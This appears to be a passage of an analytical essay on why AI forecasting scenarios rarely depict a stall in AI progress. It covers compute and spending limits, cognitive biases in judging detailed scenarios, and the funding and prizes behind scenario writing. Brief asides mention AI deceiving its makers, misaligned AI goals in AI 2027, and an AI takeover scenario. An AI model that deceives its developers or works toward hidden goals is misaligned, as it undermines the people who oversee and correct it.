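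Only the last row of the table measures a stall. Erdil's median is the latest in the table, but his forecast could be right even if AI improved every year until 2045. If progress instead stopped from 2027 to 2031, then resumed and produced transformative AI in 2037, that would be a severe stall, yet transformative AI would still arrive slightly before Ord's median date. The probability that a timelines forecast gives to late dates is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a stall.

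The 5% figure has problems too. The appliedAI Institute gives three scenarios for the next three years, a plateau (5%), progress at the recent pace (50%) and acceleration (45%), and says that one of them must come closest to what happens. Because there is no separate category for a slowdown, some slowdowns must count as plateaus, so the institute's odds of a real stall should be a little below 5%. The institute doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. The only experts it lists on timelines are the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a former chief executive of Google, a poor selection for a fair assessment of a plateau.

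More importantly, the figure covers only the three years to 2029. It leaves out a stall that begins in 2030.

Halstead's forecast allows a rough cross-check. He gives a 40% chance that no Automated Coder arrives before January 2030, and a three-year stall starting now would almost certainly have that result. Most of that 40% presumably consists of futures in which progress continues but coding turns out to be harder than it looks, so a 5% or 10% chance of an immediate stall would be consistent with his forecast. This is guesswork, because Halstead was forecasting something else. People have published dozens of dates for superhuman AI, but they seem to have made almost no forecasts of the chance of a five-year stall, which matters to anyone who finances a data centre.

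### How predictions of a stall have fared

Predictions of an AI stall have done badly so far. Some of the evidence for this comes from scenarios, which their writers don't promise will come true. But readers can still learn something about what the writers found plausible from a scenario that goes wrong in its first year.

CFG's "Plateau" depicted the models of 2026 as making mistakes in basic reasoning. By the summer of that year, AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord, who is no enthusiast, calls this impressive in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), but he also says he expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a frontier model. CFG correctly predicted that the errors would persist, but it was wrong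 to treat them as a sign that progress was ending.

In the OECD's stall scenario, AI stays at about the level of late 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, would then have gone flat in 2026. Instead, the AI Futures Project put it at 161 in August 2026 and estimated that it was rising by 15 points a year. Benchmarks can mislead, as Narayanan and Kapoor often warn, but these figures show little sign of a plateau. GO-Science's "AI bust" of 2025 didn't happen either. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

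Forecasts of rapid progress have also missed, but by smaller margins. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and it admits that the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. By contrast, all five signatories of the joint statement expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

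It is reasonable to give a stall low odds on this record, but how low is less clear. Airliners got faster for three decades before their speed levelled off, and a sceptic who predicted the end of that trend in 1940, 1945 and 1950 would have been wrong each time before finally being right. A run of failed stall predictions is good evidence that growth will continue for another year, but rather weak evidence that it will continue for another ten, particularly if the causes of growth are about to change.

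### The case for a stall around 2030

There is a decent argument that the inputs to AI progress will grow more slowly. Ord points out that compute grew so fast partly because companies kept spending more and took over chip-making capacity that had served other purposes. Neither can go on indefinitely. A company can raise AI's share of its budget from 1% to 50%, but not then to 500%, and new chip factories take years to build. The stock of human writing also runs out, since each year's new books and papers add little to what developers already have. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its uncertainty about the Automated Coder, the project made the related point that growth in compute and human labour slows "the further we project out".

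A levelling-off in spending could slow AI progress a lot. Frontier training compute has more than quadrupled every year, and the AI Futures Project credits compute with about half of all progress. Suppose that spending levels off in 2030 and better chips alone then raise compute by an illustrative 40% a year. On the logarithmic scale that matters for scaling laws, that is about a quarter as fast as quadrupling. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, overall progress would fall to around 62% of its former speed. If algorithms slowed in the same proportion as compute, because researchers had fewer new chips for their experiments, it would fall to about 24%. Five years would then bring some 15 months' worth of progress at the old rate, which is nearly a stall, even without a hard technical limit.

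The usual answer is that AI will be doing the research by then, and will find better algorithms fast enough to make up for the missing chips. But if Naam is right that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, AI doing the research would soften the slowdown, not prevent it. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that we may need better AI just to maintain it. He doesn't conclude that progress will stall, but his premises, combined with a limit on spending, come closer to implying a stall than his optimistic tone suggests.

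Forecasts differ on how soon the limits would constrain scaling. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds that money, data and power will probably allow it to continue until 2030. Revenue at AI companies was tripling each year. At that rate, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before the end of the decade, which might justify the investment. Synthetic data and data from images, sound and video should make up for the shortage of text. The largest training runs would need gigawatts of electricity, approaching the average demand of a large city, but this is not impossible to supply. Alexander expects the compute bottleneck sooner, around 2028.

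Epoch AI's conclusion that there is room for growth until 2030 often encourages people who expect rapid progress, and it should. But it doesn't show that growth can continue until 2035, and the spending required would soon become implausibly large. Kokotajlo thinks spending on data centres could pass the American military budget by 2028. If compute then kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 16 times its 2028 level by 2030, and only cheaper chips would offset the cost.

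A lot then depends on whether the crucial milestones arrive before the money runs short. Halstead gives a 40% chance that no Automated Coder exists by January 2030. In about half of those futures, he expects one to arrive in the following five years. A long stall would most naturally fall in the other half, to which he gives 20%. I wouldn't assign most of that 20% to a stall, since slow progress towards a distant goal would look the same in his forecast. But the chance of a stall is still high enough that 5% looks like an estimate for the next three years, not the next ten.

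### Whether low odds are enough

Detailed stall scenarios are rare partly because scenario writers think a stall is unlikely, which matters more because scenarios take so long to write. The AI Futures Project calls its scenarios "megaprojects" that "take so much time", and it published two in fifteen months. A small team that can write so few will naturally begin with futures it considers likely.

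The project's rule for choosing dates also makes a stall scenario less likely. According to Hamamoto, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, meaning he gave about even odds that things would go at least that fast. The default date of 2030 in *AI 2040* was Larsen's median in the same sense. The project sensibly wants to spread its scenarios across its uncertainty. But if each scenario uses one author's median date for a milestone, the milestone arrives in every scenario, and the futures in which it doesn't arrive are left out.

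*AI 2040* is also the best evidence that low odds alone don't explain why a scenario goes unwritten. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. *AI 2040* still describes the plan at length, down to how much money each citizen would receive. Any sensible estimate of the chance of a stall overlaps with that range. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished that the team had spent "a little more time" on a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls or slows down, and low probability alone can't explain why the team didn't.

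Plan A is different because it recommends the unlikely future it describes, and it goes into detail to show that governments could bring that future about. Nobody can recommend a stall in this way, even someone who would be relieved to see one, because a stall that a government chose would be a pause. Advocates therefore have no use for a stall scenario, and forecasters think something else is more likely, which leaves the writing to people who plan for things they neither want nor expect.

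## Why stories and step-by-step forecasts favour rapid progress

Even someone who plans for outcomes they neither want nor expect might find a stall scenario hard to write, because a story needs events and a stall is mainly something failing to happen. Readers also find a future more believable when it is described in detail, and so far the most detailed scenarios describe rapid progress. A writer who builds a forecast by always choosing the most likely next step will seldom choose one at which progress stops.

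These are separate problems. A good novelist could make a stall exciting, but this would do nothing about the arithmetic of step-by-step forecasting.

### A shortage of events

*AI 2027* was written to be read to the end. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Eli Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The AI Futures Project credits him with the fun parts of the story and his co-authors with the boring ones.

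Research on storytelling partly supports Lifland. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story. In an experiment with 69 people, absorbed readers also noticed fewer parts of the story that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. If the same is true of AI scenarios, saying that a scenario is only one possible future may do little to limit its influence.

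The average effect of a story is modest, though. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled 37 tests involving about 7,400 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. This means that exposure to the story explains about 3% of the variation in what people believe. Stories also aren't always more persuasive than statistics. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) pooled 15 studies and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. An official who wants colleagues to believe that AI could stall might therefore do just as well by showing them statistics.

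Most stories about AI are about AI that works. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four hopes and four matching fears. People hope that AI will give them long lives, leisure, gratification and power over others. They fear that they will lose their humanity, their usefulness and their need for one another, and that the machines will rebel. All eight outcomes require very capable AI. For *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight narratives, and only two of them, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The eight themes suggest that a writer who wants a plot about AI can find many examples of success and disaster but few of a plateau. They don't prove that nobody has written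 about a plateau, because a study of hopes and fears will miss stories in which AI is only disappointing.

Experiments on news coverage have a similar gap. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people were shown headlines. Some saw headlines about AI catastrophe, and others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The researchers had no reason to include headlines about AI that stops improving, so the study doesn't show whether a stall story would affect people less.

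An obvious objection to the idea that stalls are dull is that crashes, layoffs and bankruptcies are dramatic, and people pay to watch them. *The Big Short* is a film about a collapse in mortgage bonds, and most of *Margin Call* takes place in an investment bank over about a day. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* is a bestseller about Theranos, a company whose blood-testing technology didn't work. An AI stall could easily involve similar events, with lenders seizing data centres and executives hiding disappointing test results from investors.

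The action in these stories all happens in a short time. The fourth year of a stall is harder to write about, but not impossible. Dino Buzzati's novel *The Tartar Steppe* is about an officer who spends his career at a remote fort waiting for an attack. An AI company in the fourth year of a stall would face a similar wait, and it would also have decisions to make, such as which researchers to keep.

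The need for drama is therefore a better explanation of where stall scenarios end than of why so few people start writing them. Yitz's story stops about six months into its stall, and the Centre for Future Generations gave more space to the ending in which the plateau breaks.

### How detail changes belief

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. Relations could break down for many reasons besides an invasion, so the longer forecast had to be less likely. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the longer forecast and 0.14% for the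 shorter one.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same error helped explain the appeal of detailed scenarios, in which each event seems to follow naturally from the last.

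Psychologists have argued for decades about how much this shows. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The wording of a question also affects how often people make the error. In a question about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated the number of men out of a hundred. Ralph Hertwig, a critic of the Linda experiment, later ran new experiments with Kahneman, and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), they reported that the error appeared with some wordings and not others, and they still disagreed about what it meant.

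The Poland experiment is less open to these objections, because each analyst saw only one version and couldn't have misread it by comparing it with the other. It is also the closest to how people encounter AI scenarios, since few readers of a detailed story have a vaguer version to compare it with.

The fallacy would help a detailed stall scenario as much as any other. The invented scenario "a leading AI company fails to refinance its debts in 2028, investors panic, and frontier AI stops improving before 2030" is less likely than "frontier AI stops improving before 2030" alone, but it is probably more convincing. So far, though, most detailed scenarios have described rapid progress.

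People seem to judge a category more likely when somebody lists what is in it, which bears on the odds they give to a stall. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The appliedAI Institute's 5% was for a plateau caused by "diminishing returns or unforeseen bottlenecks". If its staff had separately estimated the chances of a shortage of data, a funding crisis, a war over Taiwan and so on, the total would probably have been higher, though not necessarily more accurate.

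Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political forecasts for two decades, tested this on experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had specialists and non-specialists judge how likely various futures were for Canada and Japan, and then work through detailed scenarios for each. The futures covered every possibility and didn't overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise they added up to more, because people raised their estimates for one scenario after another without lowering the rest. The effect was stronger among "foxes", his term for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they were also better at imagining how a given future might come about.

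Tetlock did find that thinking through alternatives to what actually happened made experts less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that they had known the outcome all along. Paul Schoemaker (1993), who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* that scenario planning deliberately uses the conjunction fallacy, because a vivid story can shake managers out of overconfidence. Both points assume that people consider several possible outcomes. Someone who reads only one long scenario tends to overestimate its likelihood and has no alternatives to correct that error.

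Vagueness can make a future seem less likely, too. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, had students imagine catching an invented illness. Students given concrete symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pains, came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation, came to think they were less likely to. "Unforeseen bottlenecks" are also hard to picture, so a forecaster who tries to imagine a stall and can't may conclude that it won't happen.

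The AI Futures Project reasonably argues that writing a scenario in detail can show the writers that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. Lifland told AXRP that while working on *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues tried to write a happy ending in which a slowdown lasted longer than two or three months. They couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic, and they took this difficulty as evidence about the world. But the project later found a way to write a ten-year delay, in *AI 2040*. If a future is hard to write, that is some evidence that it is implausible, but it may also mean that nobody has spent long enough on it.

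### Choosing the likeliest next step

Even a writer who isn't drawn to drama and is good with probabilities can go wrong by choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose that an AI project has five steps, each with a 70% chance of being on time whatever happens to the others. A writer who takes the steps one at a time will decide that each will probably be on time, and so write a story with no delays, even though the chance of all five being on time is only about 17%.

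| Delays | Possible storylines | Chance of each storyline | Chance of this many delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17% | 17% |
| One | 5 | 7% | 36% |
| Two | 10 | 3% | 31% |
| Three | 10 | 1% | 13% |
| Four or five | 6 | Under 1% | 3% |

The writer's storyline, in which there are no delays, has a 17% chance of happening, more than twice that of any other. But there is an 83% chance of at least one delay, and the average number of delays is 1.5. If each delay lasts six months, the project will on average finish nine months later than in the story, even though the writer chose the most likely outcome at every step.

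People make the same mistake when they plan their own work. One reader of Toby Ord's essay on timelines tried to explain why *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' median forecasts by comparing it with a project that someone expects to take six months. If they listed the steps, the total might be only four months. The other two months are for delays, which a person can expect without knowing which step they will affect.

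Lifland and his colleagues knew about this problem. He gave AXRP the example of a "super crazy thing" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, so a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once over three years. He said they had tried to stop the scenario from being "too normal" for this reason, and that they probably should have included more surprises. But he added that each surprise is unlikely by itself and gives critics something to attack.

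A writer could correct a scenario's shortage of surprises and still leave out every surprise that would cause a stall. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an AI model, and a whistleblower later leaks a memo to the New York Times. Both events raise the stakes and keep the plot moving. A collapse in funding could be just as likely in a given month, but it might end the plot.

The five-step example exaggerates the problem because real delays are often connected. If the only possible delay were one that held up all five steps, such as a chip shortage, the whole project would have a 70% chance of being on time, and the story without delays would be a good forecast.

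Progress can also be faster than expected. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Step-by-step forecasts can miss good surprises as well as bad ones. The two don't cancel out, because a step that should take a year can finish at most a year early but can finish five years late, and a five-year delay at the frontier would be a stall.

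### Many causes, one storyline

Another disadvantage of a stall as a storyline is that it could happen in so many ways. Data could run out, investors could lose confidence, a war could cut off the supply of chips, electricity could run short, larger models could stop getting better, or AI might never become reliable enough to do research. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of these six causes has an independent 5% chance and that any one would be enough to cause a stall. The chance that at least one happens is then 26%.

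The probability of any single stall storyline is far below that figure. The chance that investors lose confidence and nothing else on the list happens is about 4%, and every other cause has the same chance of happening alone. A writer has to choose one cause, and a reader can fairly object that the story is unlikely. Readers may make the same objection to stories about each of the other causes without ever adding up the chances.

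In this example, continued progress is still more likely than a stall, at 74%. But if each cause had a 12% chance, the chance of a stall would be 54%. The storyline with none of the six causes would have a 46% chance, compared with about 6% for each storyline with exactly one. Someone who compared the storylines one by one would therefore choose continued progress every time, even though a stall was more likely.

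The comparison is a little unfair to rapid progress, which also comes in many versions. China might or might not steal a model, and the AI might or might not be trustworthy. *AI 2027* deals with this by first settling the big questions, such as when AI takes off and whether it is misaligned, and then choosing details to match. Lifland thought the team had given only about a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI has in the story. The story includes those goals anyway, because the AI had to have some goals and no alternative was much more likely.

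The same approach would work for a stall. A writer could first decide that progress stops in 2028, then choose the most plausible cause and acknowledge that several others would also have worked. The number of possible causes helps explain why step-by-step forecasts rarely produce a stall, but it doesn't prevent anyone from writing a stall scenario on purpose. The example also assumes that the causes are independent and that each is enough to stop progress. Real causes overlap, and one alone might only slow progress, so the true chance of a stall could be well below the result of this kind of calculation.

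The Centre for Future Generations avoided the problem by starting with combinations of conditions instead of a chain of events. Its team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types of future, and drew its five published scenarios from them.

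This method can include a stall through a single "no" to the question about automated research, whatever the reason for the "no", so the stall doesn't have to compete with other storylines. The 16 factors that the team set aside included several possible causes of a stall, such as a shortage of data, a global economic crisis, limited chip supply and a Chinese move against Taiwan. The team regarded most of these as "upstream", meaning they mattered mainly through their effect on one of the nine questions.

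This is a sensible way to organise scenarios, but it groups together stalls that would require very different responses from a government. A data shortage and a war over Taiwan, for example, could both give the same "no". Before writing began, the team also ruled out one of the more eventful stalls, an escalating AI arms race between the United States and China without automated research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as such a high priority without rapid gains. That is debatable, since countries do compete over technologies that improve slowly, and a stall might tempt the country that is behind to try to catch up.

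### Why *AI 2027* was set in 2027

AI 2027 took its date from Kokotajlo's median forecast, which was still about 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, rather than from choosing the likeliest next step and leaving out the delays. The median later moved, but the story kept its date because, as Lifland told AXRP, moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. A co-author gave the same explanation in the comments on Ord's essay, and added that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise among the team.

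The team could still defend the date, because 2027 remained close to the most likely single year. Nobody can build advanced AI before today, but it could take decades, so forecasts tend to have an early peak and a long tail of later dates, which makes the median later than the peak. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites graphs from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold that both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. A story set at the peak would be more than three years ahead of the median.

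Harms also wrote that almost nobody connected with the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicted. In the discussion under *thoughts on ai 2027* on LessWrong, one contributor agreed and gave a median for human-level AI in the second half of 2028. Lifland, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elifland, later reported that the project's updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. Those odds are high enough to justify a scenario, so it goes too far to conclude, as some readers do, that its writers didn't believe their own warning. The long tail of later dates deserves a scenario too.

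The episode also shows how detail makes a date hard to change. A writer can move a vague forecast from 2027 to 2029 by changing one number. In a story told month by month, the size of the data centres, the state of Chinese AI and the name of the president may all depend on the date. The date in a long scenario may therefore reflect what its writers believed a year before publication. This doesn't always favour early dates, since a writer whose forecast had moved earlier would be left with a date that was too late.

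### The future that everyone expects

Scenario planners noticed decades ago that the most natural story to write is one in which nothing unexpected happens. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called it the "surprise-free" projection. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener extended current trends to the end of the century and used the result as a baseline for stranger variations. They warned readers not to mistake it for a prediction, since it would be very surprising if 33 years went by without any surprises.

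Pierre Wack used the same idea to change people's minds at Royal Dutch Shell, as he recounted in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In the early 1970s, most of Shell's managers expected oil to remain cheap and plentiful. Wack's team wrote that future down and asked what it would take. It needed three miracles: exploration had to succeed almost everywhere, oil-producing countries had to be happy to drain their reserves as fast as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there was so little spare capacity. The managers could see for themselves that this was unlikely before the oil crisis began in 1973.

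Wack found that managers ignored a set of scenarios if their own expectations weren't in it. He included the surprise-free future so that they would recognise it and then see how fragile it was. Peter Schwartz, who succeeded him at Shell, called such shared expectations the "official future" in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). He also warned against writing three scenarios that differ only in degree, because people will treat the middle one as the forecast. The appliedAI Institute's plateau, recent pace and acceleration scenarios differ only in degree, and the institute gives the middle one the highest probability.

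In AI, the official future varies by institution. A finance ministry that expects the 2030s to look like the 2010s would find *AI 2027* as disturbing as Shell's managers found Wack's scenarios, which is a good reason to have written it. For an AI company, or a bank that lends to one, the official future is that current AI trends continue. *AI 2027* describes an increasingly strange world, but its plot depends on those trends holding, so it is close to a surprise-free projection for these readers, who would be surprised by a stall.

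Wack's question is also worth asking about rapid progress. Rapid progress requires investors to keep funding AI, Taiwan to keep making chips, developers to find enough data and electricity, and AI to become good at research. None of these would be a miracle. Suppose there are five such conditions, each independent of the others and 90% likely to be met. All five would be met about 59% of the time, and the other 41% of cases would offer many possible scenarios for a slowdown or a stall.

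## What funders, prizes and audiences reward

A long scenario takes a small team a year or more, so it needs funding. Donors have put millions of dollars into the AI Futures Project, and no comparable sum seems to have gone to anyone writing about a stall. Writers may simply be giving donors, prize judges and readers what they want. Public records support this idea a little, but they also show that a major funder has paid sceptics well.

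### Who paid the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's largest publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long given to AI safety groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that outside evaluators recommended to him. The project's entry is the largest, at $2,035,000, or about 6% of the round. Of this, $95,000 was an advance, $500,000 was a promise to match other people's donations, and the remaining $1.44 million was an ordinary grant.

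In an appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported the same $1.44 million and another $3.05 million from private donors it did not name. Excluding the advance and the matching money, about two-thirds of the total came from these donors, whose opinions and investments outsiders can't check.

The project announced these grants in September 2025, five months after it published *AI 2027*, so they can't be the reason that scenario was about rapid progress. Its success probably helped to attract them. The grants could have influenced *AI 2040*, but they had few visible conditions. Tallinn's grant was for "general support", and the project told donors that they were betting on its team and its broad type of work, not on any specific activity.

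In the appeal, the project also gave a 25–50% chance that new endings for *AI 2027* would become a priority later in 2025. It was "especially excited" about one with longer timelines, because this would show that it wasn't confident in AGI by 2027. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) It gave higher odds, 50–75%, to an ending in which the American government responds wisely. That idea seems to have grown into *AI 2040*, while the longer-timelines ending has had no comparable treatment. The project could have funded either, so the choice seems to have been its own.

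Some donors didn't share the forecasts in *AI 2027*. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave a token sum although he found it "substantially faster than I predict". Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for Manifund, cared more about reach. He doubted that the team needed more researchers and suggested hiring people who could write for a wide audience.

The field is small. The AI Futures Project thanks two of the nine evaluators named in Tallinn's round, Malo Bourgon and Zvi Mowshowitz, for reading drafts of *AI 2027*. This is not improper, since hundreds of people read those drafts, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models. But people who read the same drafts and discuss the same forecasts may come to think the same futures are worth writing about, even if no one pressures them.

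Tallinn's other grants make it harder to believe that he deliberately favors scenarios of rapid progress. The same round included recommendations of $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the *AI 2027* website but also runs LessWrong, where Yitz posted a story about a stall. It also included $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus and $103,000 for Forethought, which published Toby Ord's case for taking late dates seriously.

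### Prizes for scenarios

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* in which entrants competed for a share of up to $100,000 by describing the world of 2045. The ground rules required that AGI had existed for at least five years by then, that technology was advancing rapidly, and that the future looked bright.

This ruled out worlds where AI stalled for good but allowed a temporary stall. A team could have written a scenario where AI stopped improving in 2025, started again in 2032 and reached AGI by 2040.

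The institute also wanted the kind of detail that stall scenarios lack. Each team had to submit a timeline with at least two events and one data point per year from 2022 to 2045, and lost marks for leaving years out. Because 144 teams took part, the rule about AGI steered a great deal of year-by-year writing away from a lasting stall. The institute made the rule because it thought media depictions of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian, and it wanted hopeful ones that included strong AI.

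In 2024 the Future of Life Institute ran a contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, in which artists and writers had to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. There were five prizes of $10,000, and the most important criterion was how well an entry conveyed the risks. The reading list included arguments against those risks, mainly so that entrants could answer a sceptical audience. A story about a stall would have been off topic, which is reasonable for a contest openly meant to publicise a danger.

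The AI Futures Project's own bounty was more open, and its terms did not exclude stall scenarios. It offered $2,500 for a "high-quality alternative scenario" and named three earlier works that would have qualified, though none of them is a stall scenario. *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* describes an AI takeover, *A History of The Future* follows AI's effects to 2040, and *AI and Leviathan* is about governments struggling to cope with AI.

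The bounty was too small to pay for much detail. Yitz's 2,300-word story would have earned slightly more than a dollar a word, but a scenario as long as *AI 2027* with its notes would have earned about seven cents a word. The AI Futures Project names no winners. It welcomed Yitz's story as just what it had hoped for and agreed that events like those could happen, but didn't mention a payment.

A training programme for AI safety researchers produced an alternative, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It is about 6,000 words long, more than twice the length of Yitz's story, and it also describes rapid progress. A few months of a trainee's time are worth far more than $2,500, so this kind of support would probably help a stall scenario more than a bigger bounty would.

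The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, tried to widen the range of AI futures under discussion with a project called AI Pathways. Its two writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, complained that people tend to focus on a few futures, often ones with AGI or short timelines. They described one future in which people build powerful AI tools with limited independence, and another in which development is decentralised and favours defensive technologies. Neither is a stall, because both depend on people steering AI in a chosen direction. The project's $5,000 prize rewarded the best comments on related forecasting questions, not new scenarios.

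The AI Futures Project still wants more scenarios. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) asked for "a large set of competing concrete scenarios", some of them predictions and others plans. He was most excited about an indefinite halt, regulation that begins in the United States, arms control for AI chips, and an international AI project modelled on CERN. Governments choose the outcome in all four. Larsen reasonably argued that unless such plans are worked through in detail, difficulties and contradictions may go unnoticed. The same could be true of a government's plans for a stall, but his examples don't include a stall.

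### Money for sceptics

In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, held a contest for essays with new arguments that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries and six winners, who received $225,000 in total.

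One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who think AI will soon make them much richer, or kill them, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect either outcome. Halperin and his coauthors thought rates were too low for that. Another winner put the chance that AI systems would deceive their makers by default at under 1%.

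Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on threats to humanity, though it hadn't funded the tournament itself. Skilled general forecasters in the tournament gave AI catastrophe much lower odds than AI specialists did, and Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". In December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, more than the roughly $5 million in known grants and pledges to the AI Futures Project.

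Judging by these sums, AI safety funders don't seem to punish doubt. The judges even liked some essays whose conclusions they rejected, because others can respond to a clear argument.

But none of the winning entries was a stall scenario. Most were about how dangerous AI would be, and the essay on markets was about investors' expectations, which could be right even if AI improved slowly every year. Sceptics had good reason to send Open Philanthropy an argument instead of a story, and the Future of Life Institute required a story with AGI in it. No prize of any size seems to have been offered for a detailed story in which AI stops improving.

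Public bodies have come closer to funding detailed stall scenarios, but only with short ones such as the OECD's "Progress Stalls" and the British government's slowdown scenarios. Among think tanks, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau".

No funder is known to have refused to pay for a stall scenario. This is weak evidence that funders are open to the idea, because lists of grants show only successful applicants. A funder might also have rejected a stall proposal because it thought work on such a future would achieve less, rather than because it preferred drama. But there is no public sign that anyone has asked for such funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, and even a generous budget for a stall scenario would be a small part of that.

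### Why competition should produce stall scenarios

Economic forecasters also compete for attention. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models how this could lead professionals with much the same information to publish very different forecasts. In the model, employers reward forecasters both for being accurate and for bringing in publicity. Only forecasters who get the number exactly right receive publicity, and they share it among themselves.

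Suppose the people who correctly forecast an outcome split publicity worth P equally. If the outcome has probability f and n people forecast it, each can expect publicity worth P × f/n. If employers care only about accuracy, everyone forecasts the average outcome. If employers care only about publicity, forecasters switch to outcomes with a higher f/n until the ratio is the same for every outcome. The number of people who forecast each outcome is then proportional to its probability, even though they all agree on which outcome is most likely.

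An invented example applies this to AI scenarios. Rapid progress has a 70% chance, and nine writers have already described it. A stall has a 10% chance, and nobody has described it. The writers who turn out to be right split a reward of 1 equally. A tenth writer who describes rapid progress can expect 0.7 divided by 10, or 0.07. One who writes the first stall scenario can expect 0.10, because nobody else would share the reward.

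If competition were the only influence, there would therefore be more stall scenarios than there are. Of ten writers, seven would write about rapid progress, one about a stall and two about the remaining possibilities.
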